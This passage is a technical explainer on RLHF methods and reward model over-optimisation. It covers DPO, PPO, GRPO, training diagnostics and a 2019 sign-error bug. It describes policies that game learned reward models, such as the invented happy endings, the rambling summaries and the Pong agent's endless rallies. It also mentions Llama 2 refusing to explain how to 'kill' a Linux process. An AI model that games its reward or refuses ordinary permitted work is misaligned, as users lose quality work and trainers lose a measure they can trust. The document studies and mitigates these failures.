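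The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it can fall even if the chosen summary becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. The lost probability goes to other summaries, perhaps ones that no labeller has seen. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward.

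DPO still suits a small budget because it needs no new responses and the pairs can come from any model. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies it to agents that carry out research tasks, for which online RL is expensive. A language model scored several attempts at each task, and the researchers paired the two best with the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs.

### Online RL with REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO

Online RL generates new responses throughout training and moves the policy towards those that score well. The simplest current version is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, known as RLOO. The policy writes $k$ summaries of the same post, and the algorithm compares each score with the average of the others:

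$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j, \qquad \text{update} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

$A_i$ is the *advantage* of summary $i$, and $r_i$ here is its score after the KL penalty. If four summaries have rewards of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1, their advantages are 0.80, −0.27, 0.40 and −0.93. The update makes the first and third summaries more likely and the other two less likely.

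GRPO subtracts the average score of the whole group, including the summary itself, so the advantages in the example become 0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.7, three quarters of the RLOO values. The original version also divides them by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

PPO doesn't need several summaries of each post. It trains a *value network*, which predicts the final reward from the text written so far. If the prediction drops when the policy writes an invented name, that token gets a negative advantage, while the tokens before it can keep positive ones. PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. For each token it computes the ratio $w_t$ between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the summary, and it minimises

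$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely. Clipping lets the algorithm make several updates on one batch. GRPO uses the same clipped loss but computes the advantages differently.

According to *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the value network requires extra computation and PPO is sensitive to its settings. Ziegler and colleagues tried to reduce computation by using one network for both the policy and the reward model, but couldn't make it work. The policy trained on far more episodes than the reward model had labels, so the reward model would have needed many passes over its labels to keep up, which led to overfitting.

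| Method | New responses during training | Models needed during training | Cost per post in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-16 | None | None | 16 summaries and 16 scores |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 16 per post, once | Policy, plus the reward model for selection | 1 summary |
| DPO on human labels | None | Policy and starting model | 1 summary |
| RLOO or GRPO | Several per post in every batch | Policy, starting model and reward model | 1 summary |
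| PPO | One or more per post in every batch | Policy, starting model, reward model and value network | 1 summary |

Best-of-16 generates 15 extra summaries of every post, so after about 133,000 posts it has generated as much extra text as an RL run of 2 million episodes. RL also uses compute for gradient updates, so a small service may never summarize enough posts for RL training to save compute overall.

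### Why two stages can beat one

Several comparisons have found that training a reward model first and then using it online gives better policies than DPO, even though DPO uses the same labels, requires far less work and in theory loses less information. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training labels and starting model provide, and the policy adds none by writing new summaries. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, examines why the two-step method has done better anyway.

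It first proves that the two routes should lead to the same policies under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation.

The researchers then tested this on Reddit summaries with language models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they used the DPO loss in both versions and trained the reward model on the same human labels from the same starting model. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compared the results with human-written summaries.

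The smaller starting model won 26.2% of these comparisons, and offline DPO raised this to 49.7%. After that first pass, a second pass over the same labels raised the win rate to 52.2%, while a round of online DPO instead raised it to 59.3%. Training on the reward model's scores therefore improved the policy more than further training on the labels did. With the larger model, offline DPO reached 54.9% and online DPO 60.8%.

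The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for the gap. The amount of new text mattered little: nearly tripling the number of posts in the online stage raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%. The variety of the labelled data didn't explain the gap either, since the gap persisted when all the pairs came from the starting model and GPT-4o supplied the labels.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a limited set of labels may be enough to learn to score summaries well but not to write them well. RL then searches only among the policies that are best under some simple scoring rule, while DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well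 as a reward model the same size as the policy.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested two such cases. When the summaries were only two words long, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to just 23.2%. When the labels came from ROUGE-L and the models couldn't see the reference summaries, online DPO barely changed the score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352.

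The ROUGE test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reward model can't learn to measure overlap with a text it never sees. Its scores were probably poor, and poor scores don't help a policy, whatever the reason. The two-word test is more convincing, but all of these experiments used small models on one task, and most used another language model as the judge.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that explicit reward models often rank responses better than the implicit ones DPO creates, but they deny that implicit models rank worse because they have to learn to write good responses. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its probability of writing a correct response rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a probability that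 starts near zero can stay near zero.

They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit reward model recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it couldn't produce a single correct route. This result weakens the argument that implicit models rank badly because generating correct responses is hard, and it is a good reason not to judge DPO by its accuracy on preference pairs.

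Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how much each kind of model depends on the exact wording of a response. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for two texts with the same meaning. An implicit model adds up scores for the individual tokens in the response. Training an implicit model can therefore raise the score of one summary without raising the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower the paraphrase's score. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, explicit models were usually more accurate. On mathematics and code, however, implicit models trained on general conversation did as well or better.

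Both explanations concern what the reward model learns. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether it also matters how recent the responses are. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses written by a copy of it, and updated that copy never (offline), every few training steps or at every step (online). A program checked the answers in mathematics, and a public reward model scored the responses to open-ended instructions in both the offline and online versions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics test and the win rates, as judged by two language models, on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions.

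| Training | Mathematics | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| DPO, new copy every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

The offline version did worst after training even though its labels came from the same source. In mathematics, there was no learned reward model, so differences in how reward models generalise can't explain the gap. Recent responses must help in some other way. They add no new information about people's preferences, but they show the mistakes the policy makes now, while the pairs in an offline dataset show mistakes it may no longer make.

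The same results are mostly good news for anyone who wants to avoid full online RL. On the tests in the table, DPO did about as well with a new copy every 10 steps as with one every step. With a new copy every 10 steps, it beat GRPO on AlpacaEval with both judges and was slightly behind it in mathematics. It did less well on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended instructions, scoring 43.0 with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 50.4 for a new copy every step and 54.3 for GRPO. In mathematics, even a new copy every 100 steps was enough. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that DPO in repeated rounds beat offline DPO, and that explicit models predicted preferences better than implicit ones. It proposes an offline method that aims to keep some of these advantages.

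For the summariser, a reasonable plan is to run DPO on the 15,200 labelled pairs first, which takes little compute and provides a baseline. The team can then generate new summaries every few updates, use the reward model to pick the best and worst, and continue training on these with the same loss. PPO or GRPO is worth the extra effort only if it beats that result in a comparison judged by people.

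### Noisy gradients and wasted prompts

Online RL can fail for reasons unrelated to the labels, and many of these problems show up in the training logs. The most familiar is the noisy policy gradient described earlier. A learned reward can make the noise worse, as the 2017 robot experiments showed. When the gradient is noisy, the average score jumps from batch to batch without a clear trend, and runs that differ only in their random seed produce different policies. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the poor performance of one policy trained on 2,500 labels to randomness in RL, since policies trained on other amounts of data had done well. They also left error bars off their chart of human comparisons because they had no estimate of how much runs varied.

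Larger batches, several responses per prompt and a lower learning rate all reduce the noise. Repeating the run with a different seed is the only direct way to tell how much noise remains.

Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward reduce the effective batch size. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics samples in each batch because the responses were all correct or all wrong. The team should log the share of such prompts and can replace those that are consistently too easy or too hard.

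### Scores that barely differ

A reward model rarely gives two summaries exactly the same score, but its scores can be so close together that the policy hardly learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this problem using *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to one prompt. They proved that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order

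$$t = \Omega\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy at the start of training. The hidden constants depend on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. If the variance falls to an eighth, the minimum time doubles. The result covers any measure of reward, including what people really want, and holds however accurately the reward model ranks the responses.

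Low variance slows training because the gradient depends on differences between scores. If those differences are tiny, the objective is almost flat around the current policy. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

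The researchers tested the idea with a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for people. They trained five other reward models on its judgments, with between 0% and 100% of the pairs coming from the policy. They also built a sixth that ranked every response correctly but gave them scores that were close together. After one pass of RLOO, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward. The policy improved much more slowly with the sixth model than with the less accurate ones. In the first two passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training directly on the true reward, because the imperfect models' scores were more spread out.

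Accuracy still matters, since a combination of variance and accuracy correlated with the improvement at 0.94, more strongly than either alone. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. The correlations in the first experiment come from only six reward models, one of them artificial, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their direction agrees with the theorem.

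The warning sign is a small spread of scores among summaries of the same post, together with an average score that barely changes. The team can check the spread before training by scoring ten summaries of each of a few hundred posts. They should measure the spread separately for each post, because the spread over the whole batch also includes differences between posts, which don't help the policy learn.

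Labeling more pairs from the policy that is about to be trained is a better way to increase the variance of the scores than multiplying them all by a constant. Multiplying by 3 increases the variance ninefold, but it amplifies errors in the scores as much as real differences and weakens the KL penalty. Razin and colleagues call such inflation potentially problematic. In their experiment, reward models trained only on other models' responses gave scores with a variance of 0.31 and ranked the policy's own responses correctly 58.7% of the time. When 75% of the training pairs came from the policy, the variance rose to 0.62 and the accuracy to 65.6%, while accuracy on other responses fell only from 76.2% to 73.2%.

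Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are. So a reward model can do well in the best-of-n trial and still train a policy slowly.

### A reward model that changes during the run

A team that collects labels during training will want to refit the reward model as new labels come in. Ziegler and colleagues did this 19 times per run, each time starting from the original language model with a new random output layer. The same summary could therefore get a different score after each refit. If the algorithm uses a value network, that network's predictions become out of date, because it learned from the old scores.

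Refitting the reward model makes the average score in the log jump, even though the policy hasn't changed. To limit this, the researchers rescaled every new reward model so that its scores for the starting model's responses had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Scores for the current policy's responses can still shift. A useful check is to score a few hundred of the policy's recent summaries with both the old and the new reward model. If the two models rank the summaries very differently, the policy is about to be trained towards a different goal.

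Batch labelling, which the researchers planned to use afterwards, avoids the problem because they refit the reward model only between runs. It also lets them examine the labels, the reward model and the policy separately when something goes wrong.

### Stale responses and mismatched software

Generating text is slow, so teams often use one copy of the policy to generate responses while another trains, which leaves the responses slightly out of date. PPO also makes responses out of date by reusing each batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so by the last pass the policy had changed three times since it generated the summaries.

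PPO corrects for this with the ratio $w_t$, and clipping limits the damage from extreme ratios. If the share of clipped tokens keeps rising, the responses are too old or the updates are too large. Making fewer passes or copying the new policy to the generating machines more often fixes this. GRPO needs more care because, as Lanchantin and colleagues note, the proof behind PPO's correction relies on a separate advantage for each step, while GRPO gives the whole response one advantage. They therefore ran GRPO only on new responses, whereas DPO worked well with older ones.

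Even new responses can be inconsistent with the policy in training, because many teams generate text with one program and train with another. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, used vLLM for generation and fairseq2 for training. Two programs can round numbers differently and so compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens from the same weights. If the difference is 1% per token in random directions, it typically adds up to about 7% over a 48-token summary and a factor of 2.7 over a 10,000-token response. The algorithm then trains on long responses using badly wrong probabilities.

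The team can easily check this before each update by having both programs compute the probabilities of the same responses and logging the ratio, which should be almost exactly 1. If it isn't, using the same numerical precision in both programs may help. If it doesn't, the algorithm can treat the responses as stale and correct for the ratio, capping the correction so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.

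### The same penalty but different distances

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the starting model. In theory each $\beta$ has one best policy and therefore one divergence, but real runs stop before they reach that policy, and how far they get depends partly on chance. On a task where they could calculate the best possible reward at a given divergence, their policies were still well short of it after 2 million episodes.

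This makes comparisons unreliable. If one reward model's policy ends at 4 nats and another's at 9, a difference in quality may come from the distance rather than the reward model. The researchers' remedy was to choose the divergence in advance and adjust $\beta$ during training to reach it:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

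Suppose the target is 6 nats, the value used for descriptive text, and the policy is at 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the formula limits to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the policy stays too far from the starting model, $\beta$ doubles after 35 such steps. When the policy is too close, $\beta$ falls in the same way. The limit keeps one unusual batch from changing the penalty abruptly.

With this controller, the divergence is no longer a useful warning, because the controller holds it near the target whatever the policy is doing. The team should watch $\beta$ instead. If it keeps rising, an ever stronger penalty is needed to hold the policy near the target divergence, which may be a sign that the policy has found a flaw in the reward model. Finding the best target still takes several runs and a comparison judged by people.

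### An alarm for runs that nobody is watching

The bug that trained GPT-2 to write sexually explicit text overnight in 2019 would have been hard to spot in any of these logs. The reward for each response is $r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$. If the bug had simply reversed the sign of this whole expression, the policy would also have earned a reward for moving away from the starting model. It would soon have written gibberish, as OpenAI says usually happens. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well. The likely result is that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, leaving

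$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The reward the algorithm was maximising would have risen steadily. The policy's divergence from the starting model would probably have looked normal, because the penalty still limited it.

OpenAI compared the missing safeguard to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. Such a safeguard works when labellers are reading new responses during the run. If a team finishes labelling before training begins, no labellers are there to stop the run, so the team needs an automatic alarm or someone on call.

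A sign error is easy to catch before the run starts. The team can send a hundred labelled pairs through the complete reward code and check that the summaries people chose usually get the higher reward. During the run, the program can have the policy summarise the same twenty posts every hour and send the results to whoever is on call. A filter for explicit text could stop the run without waiting for that person to respond. It should be separate from the reward code, so that one bug can't disable both.

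### What a reward model cures

The clearest benefit of a reward model is speed, because it scores a batch as soon as the policy has written it. In the 2019 project, the typical delay for human ratings was 30 minutes. If people rated every batch with that delay, a full run of roughly 3,900 batches would involve 81 days of waiting.

It also removes the inconsistency of individual ratings. In the earlier example with two summaries, where labellers approved A 55% of the time and B 50%, a single rating gave a gradient estimate of about +0.25 or −0.25 when the true value was 0.0125. A reward model that scored A at 0.55 and B at 0.50 would produce exactly 0.0125 from every episode. If the two scores were swapped, every episode would produce −0.0125. Individual raters' random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a reward model repeats the same error every time the policy writes a similar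 summary.

Restarting is also much cheaper, because the team can reuse the labels for any number of runs. A sign error or a bad choice of $\beta$ wastes only computing time, and the team can try several seeds and penalties.

The other difficulties of RL remain, because the policy still learns from a sample of its own responses and the algorithm still has to work out which tokens contributed to the score. A reward model can even add a problem when its scores are too close together. None of the remedies above corrects a reward model whose scores don't match what people want, so even in a stable run, the policy's scores may keep rising while its summaries get worse.

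## Detecting when a higher score no longer means a better policy

A person who rated every summary would notice if the policy kept repeating an error. Suppose it starts adding invented happy endings to its summaries of stories. A labeller may miss this a few times, but after catching it once they will mark such summaries down. The reward model keeps giving them the same high score, so each update makes the invented endings more common.

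Even without such a habit, the highest-scoring summaries tend to be ones that the reward model has overrated. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate this effect for a simple case in which the score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. If the errors have a quarter of the variance of true quality, quality rises by only 0.8 for every point that the score rises, so the policy still improves, but by less than its score suggests.

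The larger danger comes when the policy starts producing responses unlike the labelled ones. Among the starting model's summaries, longer ones may be better because they leave less out. A reward model that has learned this may give an even higher score to a rambling summary five times as long, since no label marks such a summary as worse. The Pong agent of 2017 learned to play endless rallies for a similar reason. Once higher scores go with worse responses, further training is called *over-optimisation*.

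### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where quality starts to fall takes many human comparisons, because the differences between successive stages of training are small. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project in place of people. They called it the *gold* reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

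One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as the number of samples grew.

| Samples | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
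| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The answer with the highest proxy score was right with 10 samples, but with 100 it was a wrong answer that scored much higher. The gold model also makes a mistake in the last row, where it scores the pothole above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

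Gao and colleagues described these curves using $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from the starting model. If $R$ is the average gold score minus the starting model's average, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to each curve, so $\beta$ here is not the KL penalty coefficient. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula can't hold very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

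The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n this gives

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0, \qquad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0, \qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest best-of-n score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

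The fitted constants appear only as points on charts, so the values used here are illustrative. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Reaching that distance takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Best-of-16 gives a gain of 0.99 and is far enough from the peak that over-optimisation is little reason for worry. For RL with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d = 4.48$, or about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79.

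The formulas also give the percentage of the best possible gain that remains when optimization stops before or after the peak. The table lists these percentages, which don't depend on the constants.

| KL reached | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the KL at the peak | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping too early loses less of the policy's quality than stopping too late by the same factor, so a team that isn't sure where quality peaks should stop on the early side.

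### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delay the decline. For RL, the same $\alpha$ fitted proxy reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from 20 to 41 nats and the gain rises from 1.79 to 2.24.

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the constants didn't follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons clearly raised the gold score, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't change it. The labels in this experiment had no noise. If a label with 84% accuracy is worth 0.46 of a perfect one, as estimated earlier, the summariser's 15,200 labels are worth about 7,000 noise-free ones, which is only about three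 and a half times the threshold.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimisation method mattered more than policy size, because RL reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A safe distance found with best-of-n is therefore little help in deciding where to stop PPO.

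Gao and colleagues deliberately left out one source of failure, which is that human labels may not match what people really want. Their labels matched the gold model exactly. Some evidence suggests that the curve has the same general shape with human labellers. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged summaries to be better after moderate optimisation, but that with much stronger optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

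Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve and tried to fill the gap on labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact form remains uncertain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold reward model over repeated rounds of labelling and training. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but didn't disappear, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

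*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supplies the missing formula for the number of labels. Its theoretical part proves that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The first term limits how far selection can raise quality at a given divergence. The second applies because $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ responses, and in this model the labels carry no information about any other response.

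$K$ should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$. Doubling the number of labels justifies only ln 2, or about 0.7, nats of extra divergence. This is a rough guide, because real reward models do generalise to responses that nobody has labelled.

In the experiments, the highest gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, $\ln M$ fitted about as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 compared with 0.992). The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised RL. They used no human labels and trained no policy, so the rule is still untested for PPO on human labels.

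### Low error on labelled pairs is not enough

Making the reward model more accurate gives less protection than it appears to, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They studied *regret*, the difference between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the policy that training produces. A sufficiently low average error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic distributions of training data for which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

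A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of bad summary once in 10 million attempts, the reward model scores it 1 point too high, and all other summaries get equal scores. The average error on the starting model's summaries is then 0.0000001, which no test set would detect. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each summary's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight on the penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, the extra point gives a factor of about 485 million, and the bad summaries make up 98% of the policy's output. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and they make up 0.2%, but an error of 2 points raises their share to 98%.

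A real run of 2 million episodes would probably never produce such a summary, so the policy couldn't learn to repeat it. The theorem shows only that this can happen. The practical danger is that the policy gets worse gradually, as slightly worse summaries get slightly higher scores at each step.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses is a statistically inconsistent estimate for the current policy, so more labels of the same kind need not remove the error. The paper's method retrains the reward model every few updates, giving more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chat without new labels.

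Reweighting the old pairs requires the probability that the starting model gave to each labelled response. It also gets harder as the policy moves away from the starting model. At a KL divergence of 6 nats, the policy's typical response is about 400 times as likely as it was at the start, and a few of the old pairs would receive most of the weight. Labelling fresh responses avoids this problem but costs money.

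### When errors have heavy tails

The size of the largest errors also matters. Errors are *heavy-tailed* when extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with such errors, the score can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero and true quality does not change.

For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. If the policy makes them occur once in 2,000 responses, the average score goes up by at least 5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.005 nats because the policy hasn't changed in the other 1,999 cases. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.1.

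Kwa and colleagues also proved that the best policy's true quality keeps growing as the KL penalty gets weaker, provided that errors and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit.

Two public reward models have been checked for heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search found strings of tokens with very high scores, but the chat model was so unlikely to write them that they were useless to a policy. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

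This is reassuring about the catastrophic case, though light-tailed scores don't strictly prove light-tailed errors, and two models are a small sample. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. If it held and errors had light tails, Gao and colleagues' curves should not have turned down, but they did. In practice, errors correlate with features such as length. Capping the score is an easy precaution, since a bounded reward can't have heavy tails, but it doesn't help with errors of ordinary size.

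### Objective mismatch

A policy can also perform worse than expected without exploiting any error in the reward model. Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the wider problem *objective mismatch* in *The Alignment Ceiling*. A team trains the reward model to agree with labels, trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, and then judges the result by something else, such as benchmarks or users' opinions. Each step has its own measure of success, and improvement on one measure doesn't guarantee improvement on the next.

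Over-optimisation is a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, but the labels can also be a poor match for the final use. Even if the reward model predicts labellers' choices well and the policy learns them faithfully, users may dislike the result because they care about something the labellers didn't judge. Lambert and Calandra mention Llama 2's chat model, which refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a running program. They also criticise the habit of looking for stable runs in which the reward keeps rising, because this selects policies by a reward that may be unreliable.

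They recommend changing one component at a time while keeping the evaluation fixed. Their position paper has no new experiments, but the RewardBench 2 tests described earlier support this advice, since reward models with quite different benchmark scores produced similarly good policies. For the summariser, this means comparing every version of the policy using the same posts, instructions and labellers.

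### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, so that a response has to mislead most of them to get a high score. Whether this works depends on how similar their mistakes are. For $J$ models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another (a different $\rho$ from the starting model), Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error as

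$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.68$\sigma^2$, about what one and a half independent models would give. Adding more models cannot bring it below 0.6$\sigma^2$.

Some teams use disagreement within the ensemble as a warning, but it can't reveal a shared error. If all five models score copied sentences too high by the same amount, the error causes no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish this case from one in which copied sentences really are better, so detecting the error requires an outside measure, such as human labels. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps because it brings the score closer to the true reward, but averaging doesn't remove an error common to every model.

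*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes an ensemble among its baselines. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, the ensemble raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.8% to 69.9% and gained between 0.7 and 2 points on three other tests. With 400,000 pairs, it scored 67.0% on RewardBench, slightly below a single model's 68.2%. These figures measure accuracy on fixed pairs, so they don't show how the ensemble would perform during policy training.

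### Stronger KL penalties

A stronger KL penalty may improve the policy no more than stopping training sooner would. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score at the same distance from the starting policy, but no measurable gain in the gold score. They warned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), reasoning models that had more conservative offline training exploited the reward model's errors more during later online RL. The conservative training should have kept the policy close to its reference model and made the online stage safer. The reward came from an ensemble of three small models trained on resampled versions of the same data. The finding concerns one kind of failure, on responses unlike the reward model's training data, and it isn't an argument against a KL penalty during online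 RL.

Software can also weaken the penalty without anyone noticing. Some implementations clip extreme values of $\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$ before computing the penalty, which makes it too small for responses that have become far more likely. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that the resulting mismatch between the intended and computed penalties can remain however much data the team collects. The team should log the unclipped values and the share that are clipped.

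### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model treats a response's score as uncertain instead of giving a single number. In the version by Duan and colleagues, the score is a sum of many factors, each with a strength in the response and a weight shared by all responses. The strengths and weights can't be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. This is meant to make a superficial feature such as length lose its weight unless it helps consistently.

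On pairs where the worse response was deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for a Bayesian one. In a best-of-n test measured against a gold model, the ordinary model began to select worse responses as the KL divergence grew, while the Bayesian model's selections kept improving.

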